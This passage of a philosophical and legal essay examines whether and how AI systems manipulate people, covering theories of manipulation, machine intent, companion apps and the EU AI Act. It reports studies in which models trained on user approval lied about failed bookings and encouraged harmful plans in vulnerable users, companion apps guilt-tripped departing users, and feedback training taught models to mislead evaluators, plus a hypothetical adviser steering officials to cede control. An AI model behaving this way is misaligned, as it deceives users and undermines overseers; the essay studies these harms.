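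Felicia Ackerman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that no definition of manipulation will fit every case. She lists features associated with it, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but argues that none is necessary or sufficient on its own. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, ends its review of earlier theories with a similar suspicion. If they are right, the adviser may be a borderline case that the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't settle. It has few of the features on Ackerman's list, while the companion has most of them. The adviser could still be harmful. People developed the word for influencers of roughly their own ability, and didn't need to decide whether it applied to one that could reliably steer them with the truth.

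### What is wrong with manipulation

The simplest complaint about manipulation is that it harms its targets, but harm can't fully explain what is wrong with it. Manipulation can take people's money, keep them in abusive relationships or lead them to bad decisions, and Barnhill's version of the trickery account partly builds harm in by referring to the target's self-interest. But Greenspan gives the example of Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him for a turn. She says no harm is done, though he clearly manipulates them. Some manipulation even benefits its target. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to return. He may be justified, but it would still have been better to help her some other way, if he could.

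For Susser and colleagues, the deeper problem is lost autonomy. An autonomous person, in their sense, can deliberate, act on the result, and endorse her reasons as her own. She doesn't have to examine every step she takes, as long as she could roughly explain why she acted and stand by that explanation. Hidden influence undermines her autonomy because she doesn't know what she is responding to. Proponents of the pressure account can make a related complaint, that the manipulator has made it harder for her to do what she thinks best.

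Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much, because a manipulator usually leaves the choice to the target and even depends on her making it. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. One can reply that leaving someone a choice is a weak defence if false information prevents her from getting what she has chosen to pursue, and that the manipulation people welcome in courtship may not be the wrongful kind. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, by Klenk and Jeff Hancock, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces its users' autonomy needs evidence beyond the fact that it manipulates them.

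A third complaint is that manipulation is disrespectful because the manipulator treats a person as a device to operate. This complaint, which has roots in Kant, fits the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Claudia Mills develops it for a form of trickery in which the manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. She writes that such a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Those who make this complaint must avoid implying that respectful people never appeal to each other's feelings. The carelessness that Klenk finds in manipulation resembles this kind of disrespect, though he treats the wrongness of manipulation as a separate question.

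How worrying a superintelligence would be depends partly on which of these objections is right. If only harm matters, an adviser that steered everyone towards good health would be no cause for worry. If autonomy matters too, the same adviser could be worrying, and more so the more decisions it influenced. On the disrespect view, a single patient would have a complaint even if the adviser influenced nobody else, provided a machine can show disrespect.

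The adviser's patient, though, might easily pass the test for autonomy that Susser and colleagues propose. He could give accurate survival figures as his reason for having the operation and explain why they mattered to him. He might no longer stand by that explanation if he learned that the adviser had picked those facts out of a thousand because they would get him to agree. Or he might not mind, if he thought the operation was a good idea anyway. Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship may explain his complaint better, if he has one. Poker players expect their opponents to bluff, but a patient who asks for advice expects help in making up his mind, and this adviser had already chosen the answer it would lead him to.

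## Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

The manipulators in most philosophical examples want something. Iago wants to ruin Othello, and Ana wants a clean kitchen. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires a guilty mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that, on her view, manipulators must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it, but needn't realise that they intend to manipulate. Kate Manne thinks even an unconscious motive can be enough. Someone might shower neglectful relatives with presents, sincerely believing that she is being generous, when her real motive is to make them feel guilty.

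The feed doesn't seem to have even an unconscious motive, and it has no aim to pursue recklessly unless its ranking formula counts as one. So if Baron or Manne is right, the feed doesn't manipulate anyone.

Superintelligence is defined by ability, so a system could conceivably understand people well enough to out-negotiate every human without having motives of the kind that Baron and Manne have in mind. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have an intention, and on some views it takes consciousness. If one of these views is correct, a system without consciousness could talk a government into handing over its power stations without manipulating anyone, although the government would still have lost control of them.

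### Three answers

In "Manipulative Machines", Pepp and colleagues consider three answers to whether a machine without intentions can manipulate. The conservative answer is that our present concept of manipulation already covers machines. Influence-based accounts such as Wood's and Barnhill's focus mainly on what the influence does to its target, and with a small change they apply to a social media feed as well as to a human manipulator like Iago. On this view, philosophers who required an intention had generalized too much from human examples.

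Calling a machine manipulative can be useful even if it isn't literally true. Saying that a chess program wants to trap their queen helps people play against it, whether or not it wants anything. Someone who thinks of her feed as trying to keep her up all night may sensibly leave her phone in another room. This usefulness might seem to make it unimportant whether machines literally manipulate, but loose talk has no clear limits. People also say that a printer hates them when they are only venting frustration. A regulator deciding whether to fine a company needs to know when calling a machine manipulative is apt and when it is only venting of this kind.

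The ameliorative answer is that we should revise the concept to serve our purposes better. Astronomers did something similar when they redefined "planet" in 2006. We might want a concept that picks out influence people have reason to resist and helps us decide who ought to prevent it. Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour this answer. One worry is that anyone who dislikes the feed could redefine the word so that the feed counts as manipulation. A revised concept therefore has to keep whatever made us care about manipulation between people and exclude influences that nobody would call manipulative on reflection.

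The conservative and ameliorative answers could lead to the same definition. They would then differ only on whether it describes the concept we already have or improves on it, and we can test the definition without settling that.

### Daniel, Jane and the explanatory condition

If we just drop the requirement of intention from an influence-based account, too much counts as manipulation. The Cardiff University post gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks a lot like his former partner and feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel's desires in a way that bypasses his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

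Objects can have the same sort of effect. The chapter has an example about a woman called Jane and a streak of mud. Suppose the mud looks like a snake, and Jane panics and abandons a walk she wanted to finish. It would be absurd to say the mud manipulated her.

Pepp and colleagues therefore add a requirement about why the influence is there. On their account, a feature or behaviour is manipulative only if:

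1. it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
2. this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

We can call requirement 2 the explanatory condition. The stranger's face doesn't meet it, because Daniel's likely reaction has nothing to do with why the stranger looks that way. The mud doesn't meet it either, because rain would have left it on the path even if it frightened nobody.

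The feed does meet it. Suppose one video has an expected viewing time of 10 seconds and another has 6, so the feed shows the first. If dread accounts for half of those 10 seconds, the first video would have scored only 5 without it, and the feed would have shown the second. The first video is therefore on the screen partly because it holds people in a way they wouldn't choose. A critic could reply that the feed selects for watch time and not for dread, since it would also have shown a delightful video with the same score. That is true, but dread is still part of the reason it showed this one.

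The condition also covers machines that only answer questions. Suppose trainers reward such a machine whenever readers rate an answer as helpful, and it starts answering worried patients in a soothing tone that stops them from asking more questions. If the tone persists because soothed patients give high ratings, the machine is manipulating them. If the trainers had instead rewarded agreement with a panel of doctors, and the tone came from the doctors' writing, the machine wouldn't be manipulating patients, at least under this condition, even if they read the same words.

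Applied strictly, the condition limits what a machine can manipulate people into. The Instagram algorithm in the Cardiff story learned from viewing times and clicks on advertisements, so it manipulated its frightened viewers into watching and clicking, and perhaps into wanting guns, if that was why they clicked. But no purchase affected its training, so any guns they then bought would be a terrible side effect.

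### Orchids and babies

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female insects. Males try to mate with the flowers and carry off pollen. Plants that fooled more males left more offspring, so the tendency to fool males helps explain the resemblance. The orchid has no intentions, but it meets the explanatory condition as well as the feed does.

Pepp and colleagues could reply that insects have no rational decision-making to bypass, so the orchid fails requirement 1. This seems right, but it works only because the victims are insects. A baby's cry gets parents out of bed before they have thought about whether to go, and natural selection presumably favoured cries that had this effect. Yet few people would seriously say that a newborn manipulates its parents.

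It seems better to deny that a baby's cry bypasses reason in the relevant sense than to call it harmless manipulation. Parents who thought about it calmly would want a crying baby to wake them, whereas many of the feed's users wouldn't want dread to keep them watching. But this answer relies heavily on what people would endorse. The explanatory condition separates influences that exist because of their effects from accidental ones, and we still need an account of bypassing reason to say which of the non-accidental ones are manipulative.

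In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk separates being manipulated from someone's acting manipulatively, and holds that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, technology can manipulate us because it can enable injustice. The baby presumably does not manipulate its parents, since it has done them no injustice. However, people who disagree about whether the feed manipulates its users will often also disagree about whether it treats them unjustly, so this account may not settle many arguments.

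### Blame

If manipulation doesn't require intention, it may seem not to involve blame either, since it makes little sense to accuse a ranking formula of anything. A footnote in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) supports this worry. It relates their terms to an earlier distinction between responsibility and blame, in which blame is roughly blameworthiness together with intention.

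Pepp and colleagues reply that we should look at the companies' conduct. If we insist on finding an intention, we will search for an engineer who meant to manipulate people, and in cases like the Instagram one there isn't one to find. If we accept that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, we can ask whether the company took enough precautions before releasing it. Lack of intent doesn't excuse the company, just as it doesn't excuse a dairy that sells contaminated milk.

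This is a convincing argument about regulation, and it doesn't let companies escape responsibility by blaming their software. But it may not give the user everything she wanted from the accusation. If she feels that someone has been manipulating her, she will learn instead that a company was negligent, which is a different complaint. I suspect many people would find it less satisfying but just as serious.

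The concept of intention is harder to do without in criminal law. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, discusses algorithms that learn to do something criminal without instruction from their owners. Someone who knowingly encourages a crime can be guilty of assisting it, but only if there is a crime. An algorithm can't commit one, so its owner may escape this kind of liability. Ashton thinks a definition of intent for algorithms would help, partly because it would make it harder for an owner to claim ignorance of what the algorithm intended.

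### Functional intent

Carroll and his co-authors, including Ashton, define intent in a way that could apply to a machine whether or not it is conscious. They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers.

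Carroll and colleagues want a concept of intent because a system can have an incentive to influence people without acting on it. Training may have been too short, or the system too simple, for it to find the behaviour that would be rewarded. A system can also influence people by chance, for example while it tries random replies early in training. Carroll and colleagues think that a definition without intent might wrongly count such accidents as manipulation. The explanatory condition also avoids this particular problem, since the effects of a random reply don't explain why the system gave it.

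Intent still has to be defined precisely enough to test for. Ashton's most basic definition, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, has four conditions. A system intends a result through an action if:

1. it had alternative actions,
2. it can observe when the result occurs,
3. it foresees that the action will cause the result, and
4. the result is beneficial for it.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, roughly, a system intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected utility according to its own model of the world and its own utility function.

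Ashton draws on the law, under which a person can intend a result without wanting it for its own sake. In a 1960 case, a court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of doing so. A person can also intend an unlikely result, as an assassin does when he fires from so far away that he will probably miss. The legal term "oblique intent" covers foreseen side effects. A man who blows up an airliner for the insurance money may not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb goes off.

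The feed comes close to meeting Ashton's conditions. It has other videos it could show, it records how long the user watches, it predicts this in advance, and longer watching raises its score. So it arguably intends her to keep watching. It doesn't intend to frighten her, because it can work without representing fear. Some much more impressive systems do worse on condition 3. Ashton points out that "model-free" reinforcement learning, which has produced superhuman game players, doesn't have to explicitly predict the outcome of any action. Such a system repeats actions that previously earned reward, which is closer to habit than to planning.

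### A companion that hears "goodbye"

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a scripted farewell. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used at least one tactic the researchers counted as emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, pleading, or describing the character grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, produced none.

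The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell, and then left or stayed as they liked.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea that it exists only for the user and needs her | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
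| A complaint that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The participants' ratings gave no sign that guilt explained the extra messages, although the plea looks designed to make people feel guilty. Anger helped to explain them for every tactic and curiosity helped for the hint, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers read a sample of 250 conversations that continued and found that about three quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Some of the increase is therefore people saying goodbye twice, since a plea, unlike a friendly goodbye, invites them to. The experiment shows that the replies delay people by a minute or so, but it doesn't show how they affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

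A companion that answers this way meets two of Ashton's conditions for intending to keep the user talking, and nobody outside the company can say whether it meets the other two. It has alternatives, since it could say goodbye politely, and it can observe the result, because the user's next message either arrives or doesn't. Whether it foresees the result is unknown. De Freitas and colleagues recorded what the apps wrote, and a plea looks the same whether it comes from a prediction or a habit. It is also unclear whether the system benefits from the result. The company may earn more from longer conversations, but the software benefits only if they raised its score in training or serve some goal it has.

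If a companion did predict that guilt would keep her talking, it would also intend the guilt, as a means to that end, even though the prediction was probably wrong. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) summarises Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent, one of which is that intent must not depend on success. It also criticises Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions for not meeting several of these requirements.

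The figures for Jessie show another difference between the two definitions. A companion that values only further messages, and knows the averages in the table, would do better to use the hint than to plead, since the hint brings nearly four times as many messages. If it pleads anyway, it doesn't intend the plea by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's third condition, because it had a better option, but by Ashton's conditions it can still intend to keep her talking. Ashton's answer seems closer to ordinary judgement, since a burglar who chooses the second-easiest window still intends to break in.

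The explanatory condition also raises the question of whether the real apps plead with users because pleading keeps them talking. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else. The apps' language models may instead have picked up clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction. Flourish showed none of this behaviour, which fits the idea that commercial incentives are responsible, but it is one app and differs from the others in many ways.

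The mix of tactics gives a little evidence the other way. If the companies had trained their apps hard to prevent people from leaving, we would expect many hints about what the user would miss, because these worked best. In a further experiment, such hints also made people no keener to give up the app than a neutral reply did, while pleas made them much keener to give it up. But the hints made up only about 16 per cent of the manipulative replies, compared with 34 per cent for complaints about leaving too soon and 21 per cent for pleas and similar replies. This evidence is weak because regular users may respond to pleas differently from paid strangers.

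### Training on approval

Training a system helps show why it behaves as it does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. They had it talk to users simulated by language models, and repeatedly trained it to give more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down.

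In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, some users rewarded the model for supporting harmful plans, such as returning to drugs, and it learned to encourage them. When only 2 per cent of users were of this type, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

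Safeguards helped only partly. In the booking setting, having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model then tended to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. A company that relied on those tests could have concluded that its model had become safer.

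These models plainly meet the explanatory condition. The original model almost never behaved like this, apart from giving some bad advice, and training on approval made the behaviour common. It is less clear whether the models had functional intent. When the researchers asked a model to write out its reasoning before it replied, it usually justified a harmful answer as being for the user's own good, sometimes while planning to deceive her. Williams and colleagues say that this would look like evidence of an intent to manipulate if the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer. But written reasoning doesn't always do so, and they suspect that training had distorted it into a justification for whatever earned reward.

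No real people took part, and the researchers explicitly described most of the gullible users as gullible. The models were also small even by 2024 standards, so the study shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in products. The later audit of companion apps found similar behaviour on the market but didn't establish its cause. In 2026 Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar problem in the far more capable Mythos 5, whose reasoning about simulated targets conveniently permitted its attacks. They didn't trace this to training on approval, but it is another reason to be careful about inferring a model's intentions from what it writes.

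A superintelligence that predicted people's reactions and chose its words accordingly would have functional intent if anything does. This could be hard to show, because, as Carroll and colleagues warn, an AI might not divide the world into beliefs, preferences and moods as we do. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence a mind, even when it had that result. The explanatory condition may be easier to check, because an investigator could retrain a system without the reward for influence and see whether the behaviour disappears. It also covers more cases, since it includes both replies that a system chose because it predicted their effect and replies that became habits in training because of their effect. Someone concerned about manipulation by machines therefore has good reason to prefer the explanatory condition, and to treat intent as evidence of how adaptable the manipulation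 is likely to be.

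## What carries over from platforms, in theory and in law

Much of the theory of manipulation by machines comes from studying platforms. A superintelligence would differ from platforms' algorithms in several ways. These differences are often only a matter of degree, but a method for finding or preventing manipulation could work on those algorithms and still fail on a superintelligence.

### From ranking videos to advising people

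A feed chooses among videos that people have already made, while a superintelligence could compose a new message for each reader. The claim that selection alone can manipulate people still applies, because even when the adviser states only truths, something determines which truths it states. But the assumption that outsiders can inspect the material no longer holds. If a feed promotes a cruel video, other people can watch it and complain, whereas a composed answer might appear only once, to one person.

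A language model builds a reply by picking one fragment of text after another from a fixed vocabulary, so composing is arguably just choosing from a longer list. But if an answer has 20 sentences and each could take 10 forms, there are 10²⁰ possible answers, a hundred billion times as many as the videos on a site with a billion of them. A regulator can order a company to take down a video, but to get rid of the most manipulative answers, the company would have to change the system that writes them.

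Platforms also predict people mostly by their resemblance to others. Suppose an advertisement puts nobody off and raises the share of viewers who buy a product from 2 to 3 per cent. Among a million viewers, 10,000 more buy it, but the other 99 per cent do what they would have done anyway. By contrast, a detailed model of one patient might predict what she will do after hearing a particular sentence. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argue in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that exploiting groups and exploiting individuals need different laws. Exploiting a group means finding a measurable trait that predicts its members' behaviour, such as a dislike of losses. Exploiting an individual usually starts with learning intimate facts about her, so privacy law can do more to prevent it.

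The worry about platforms targeting people's weaknesses also applies to superintelligence, but reassuring averages can hide harm to a few people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained gave bad advice only to the 2 per cent of simulated users who rewarded such advice. An auditor who read such a system's conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 per cent chance of seeing none from that 2 per cent.

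A sceptic could reply that feeds already adapt to each user, and that a model of one person would rely on data about many. There may also be limits to how well anything can predict an individual. For example, a patient's decision might depend on what his sister says at dinner, which no model of him contains.

A platform's behaviour is easier to understand because its score is narrow. Anyone who knows that a feed ranks by watch time can guess which influences to look for, and the company can change the formula. It still makes sense to ask which influences a system's training or goal rewards, however capable the system is. But if an AI adviser's goal were to cut a hospital's costs, changing the minds of patients, surgeons, journalists and the health minister could all help, and nobody could list every useful change in advance. Watch time also depends on nearly everything in a person's life,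 including her sleep and friendships, but a feed optimised only for the next video is not rewarded for any extra viewing that making her lonely might later produce.

How far ahead a system plans therefore matters. Some platforms may already have reasons to change people slowly. Franklin and colleagues mention research suggesting that recommendation systems can have an incentive to make their users more predictable. A superintelligence could plan over years, as some human manipulators do. A con artist may repay several small loans on time so that his victim will trust him with a large one. Each repayment looks honest, but it is part of the fraud because he makes it to win trust he plans to exploit. An AI adviser could likewise give an official excellent advice on small matters for a year so that she trusts it on a large one. The ordinary concept of manipulation easily covers this, but checking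 messages one by one, as platforms do when they moderate content, would not detect it.

Finally, critics of a platform can usually ask who profits. That question still works if a company trains an AI adviser to recommend the company's own drugs. But if the adviser has acquired an aim that nobody gave it, the question may have no useful answer, and the adviser may be misleading the company too. Today's feeds are a partial precedent, since an algorithm can frighten viewers without any engineer wanting it to, but the company still earns money from those viewers. A company whose system worked against it would be a victim as well as a suspect, which seems like more than a difference of degree.

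The sceptic is right that some cases fall between feeds and stronger systems. An AI companion composes its replies and remembers one person, but it is probably optimised for a narrow score and serves a company's purposes. We can therefore learn something about stronger systems from evidence about companions, but remedies designed for feeds may not keep working.

### Revealing the influence

If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues hold, the natural remedy is to reveal the influence. A company could tell users that they are talking to a machine, what the machine's influence is for, or how it works.

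Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that telling people they are talking to a machine will protect them from manipulation by an AI companion. He cites a study in which some users mistook a chatbot for a human even though it was explicitly labelled as a chatbot, and he says there is growing evidence that such labels deepen people's trust. Someone who talks to a companion every night probably already knows it is software, and she stays because of how its replies make her feel.

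Revealing the purpose does more. Suppose the adviser tells a patient that it chose this answer from a thousand true ones because it predicted that this one would get him to accept the operation. He can understand this without following the prediction, just as a shopper can understand that a car salesman works on commission, and both then have a reason to be careful. But the shopper knows something about cars and salesmen, so she can judge roughly how much to discount what she hears. To do the same, the patient would need to know what he would have decided after a fair answer, and he can't find that out by thinking harder. If he ignores the warning, the adviser steers him, and if he rejects the advice altogether, he may miss an operation he needs.

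Publishing the adviser's reasoning wouldn't help much either if it ran to millions of steps, or didn't divide into steps a person would recognise. The adviser could write a summary, but it could choose among accurate summaries by their effect on the patient, as it did with answers. A summary that admitted bias, for example, might make the patient trust the adviser more, because people tend to trust those who admit to their biases. A better explanation would have to come from something the adviser doesn't control, such as an independent investigator with access to the answers the adviser rejected.

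Some influences keep working on people who understand them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and they still look unequal after you measure them. Knowing about the illusion still helps, because you can use a ruler instead of trusting your eyes. Similarly, a woman who knows why her companion app pleads with her may still feel guilty at bedtime, but she can delete it the next morning. Disclosure would help the adviser's patient less, because he had no independent way to judge the answer when he asked, and a human doctor might know less than the adviser does.

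Susser and colleagues could reply that their account correctly condemns an influence nobody can properly explain to its target, because that influence is still hidden. But they also require the influencer to intend the hiding. An adviser's reasoning might be impossible to follow simply because it is complicated, even if its makers published everything they had. Under Susser and colleagues' account, the adviser's influence wouldn't be manipulation, even though the patient would be no better able to resist it.

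### When nobody foresaw the influence

When a platform harms its users, people generally blame its designers and operators. A company can be negligent without intending harm, but usually only if it could have foreseen the harm. The makers of a superintelligence might say that they could not have foreseen the harm it caused.

How good an excuse this is depends on what they needed to foresee. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible even if they couldn't foresee which child would pick it up. Engineers might have no way to predict that an adviser would exploit a rivalry between two hospital managers, but they can predict that a system trained on people's approval may learn to win it by bad means, because researchers have shown this in simulations. According to Gizmodo's *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows*, researchers at Anthropic and at Chinese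 and American universities also found that training on human feedback taught a language model to convince its evaluators of wrong answers, although this was not the aim. After results like these, a company can't credibly claim to be surprised by the general kind of harm.

Even if the kind of harm was unforeseeable, a legislature could still make the company pay for it. Many legal systems have such a rule, called strict liability, for people who keep dangerous animals. The owner of an escaped tiger must compensate the people it injures even if he built a good cage. Strict liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. But it works only if somebody notices the harm and can trace it, and the victims of a skilled manipulator may never complain. Also, no company could compensate a country for losing control of its government.

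It therefore makes sense to look at the earlier decision to release a system when nobody could predict or check how it would influence people. The less predictable the system was, the harder that decision is to defend. One objection is that inventors could never foresee all the effects of their inventions, and we don't blame the first printers for every later pamphlet. But a company can often run more tests, start with fewer users or withdraw a system that turns out badly. A company that did none of these can't excuse itself by saying that the system surprised everyone.

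Blame can also fall on people who act under an AI's influence. Krook describes a British man who was prosecuted after a chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Blame is less clear for an official who signs a disastrous order after a year of accurate briefings from the adviser. She listened to a source with an excellent record, as we would want a conscientious official to do. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for her signature, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The company could still have a duty to repair the damage and to stop the adviser from doing it again.

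### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

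The main aid to interpretation is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which dates from February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because the fines are so high, the Commission recommends reading the prohibitions narrowly. The one on manipulation forbids companies and others to market, put into service or use an AI system if:

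1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
2. these have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
3. people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and
4. this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

"Subliminal" covers pictures that flash by too fast to notice, but the European Commission also applies it to other influence that people are unaware of, for example because they don't know how it works. Franklin and colleagues recommended a similarly broad definition while the Act was still a draft. Few buyers know exactly how an ordinary advertisement works on them, so on this reading the word excludes very little, and what the Act prohibits depends mostly on its other conditions.

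The Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" to include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for instance because they learned manipulative techniques from their training data or because such techniques earned good ratings. It excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took suitable precautions. This interpretation comes close to the explanatory condition, that a behaviour occurs partly because of its influence on people. The Act doesn't require the influence to be hidden, either. Its introductory text also covers people who know about an influence but can't resist it, so a guilt trip could qualify.

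A technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that makes up a fact by mistake may fall outside the prohibition if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the chatbot is not intended or used for sensitive purposes such as health care or elections.

Because the wording is "objective or effect", an authority does not have to prove what anyone intended. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and legislators later added effects. If an authority does rely on an objective, it can be one that the system itself pursues. "Materially" excludes minor influences. The Commission borrows the EU consumer law test of whether a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. For highly personalised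 manipulation, it allows authorities to consider the effect on a specific person instead, which on paper deals with the problem of misleading averages.

The European Commission expects a person making an informed decision to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect his behaviour. Nobody could understand in detail how a superintelligence might affect him. If a court applied this requirement strictly, no decision made with a superintelligence's help would count as informed, even if the advice was good. A court would more likely require only a general awareness that the system could influence him.

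Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Future of Privacy Forum lists what authorities should consider, including how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Loss of autonomy is not one of the main types of harm, although protecting autonomy is part of the prohibition's stated purpose. The prohibition may therefore allow a system to undermine people's autonomy if it does them no other significant harm. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to cover distorted preferences as well as distorted behaviour, because a changed preference may not affect what someone does until much later. The final Article 5(1)(a) refers only to behaviour.

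### The feed and the companion under the Act

Videos that hold a user's attention through dread probably meet the first three conditions. The feed selects them because they keep people watching, and the user would otherwise have gone to bed. But a lost hour isn't significant harm, and under the Act's Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Some feeds do much more harm. Krook cites a British coroner's finding that recommended images and videos of self-harm contributed to a teenager's death. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful uses of addictive design, and that the Digital Services Act and consumer law may cover others.

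The companion's plea at bedtime delays its user by a minute or so, which is harmless on any one night. Krook expects the AI Act to fail in such cases, because a chatbot can worsen someone's mental health over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act's wording doesn't obviously exclude this kind of harm. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate and may not be apparent at first, and that authorities can act before it happens. Evidence is the harder problem, because an authority would have to show a plausible causal link between the companion's replies and the decline of someone who may have been lonely before downloading it.

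Companions came up repeatedly in the Commission's consultation in summer 2025, which drew 547 responses. In its 2026 report, the Commission promised to monitor them closely but did not propose a new prohibition. It also admitted that there was still little practical experience with the existing prohibitions.

### Where the Act misses the adviser

Suppose the adviser leads a patient to accept an operation by choosing among true answers. On the Commission's broad reading, this technique may well be subliminal, because the patient doesn't know how the adviser chose. But he knows his options and the risks, and he can explain his decision. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. An authority could use that ruling against an adviser that quoted a survival rate it expected the patient to misunderstand. If he ends up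 with an accurate picture, though, the authority can't identify a distortion. And if he recovers, there is no significant harm, even if the adviser would have steered him just as readily towards an operation he didn't need.

It is reasonable for the law not to cover this case. A court would find it very hard to decide whether good medical advice was given for the right reason, and a fine of 7 per cent of turnover shouldn't depend on the answer. But this means Article 5 doesn't address the objection that manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them.

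A more worrying gap concerns harm that builds up across many people. Suppose the adviser persuades 500 officials to hand over one routine decision each. Every official saves time and makes fewer mistakes, and the only harm is that the government can no longer easily take the decisions back. The Act recognises harm to groups, but an authority would have to connect that harm to a manipulative technique, and the adviser may have given each official only sound reasons.

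The Act also leaves unprotected some of the people whose judgement matters most for safety. It doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions, or to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So the prohibition would not cover an adviser that misled the engineers testing it before release, or one that misled generals and had no other users. The European Commission gives the example of a system that behaves well only while people are evaluating it, which may be prohibited if it is likely to cause significant harm. But for a system still in development, the prohibition could apply only after the evaluators had approved it.

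The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly fills these gaps, because it deals with risks before there is a victim. It is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the Act's rules for general-purpose models in other ways. ALLAI's policy analysis (2025) reports that the Code names four risks that need particular attention: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories must work out scenarios for how each risk they identify could arise in the real world. A system that got its way by influencing officials might belong under both manipulation and loss of control, so it helps that the same people have to consider both.

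From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it. How much the Code achieves will depend on what developers take "harmful manipulation" to mean. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complains that the Code is too vague about risks to democracy, which are mentioned specifically only under that heading. The same vagueness could matter for the adviser, because a developer who understood manipulation as lies and threats could write scenarios and run tests for both and find nothing wrong with the adviser.

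## Influence by true statements and good arguments

People can mislead each other without saying anything false. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who says that some people may pay higher taxes under his plan, when he knows everyone will. A news channel can report one real crime after another by members of some group until its viewers wrongly believe the group is unusually criminal. An AI adviser that did this would be deceiving people, and its conduct would be wrong on most accounts of manipulation.

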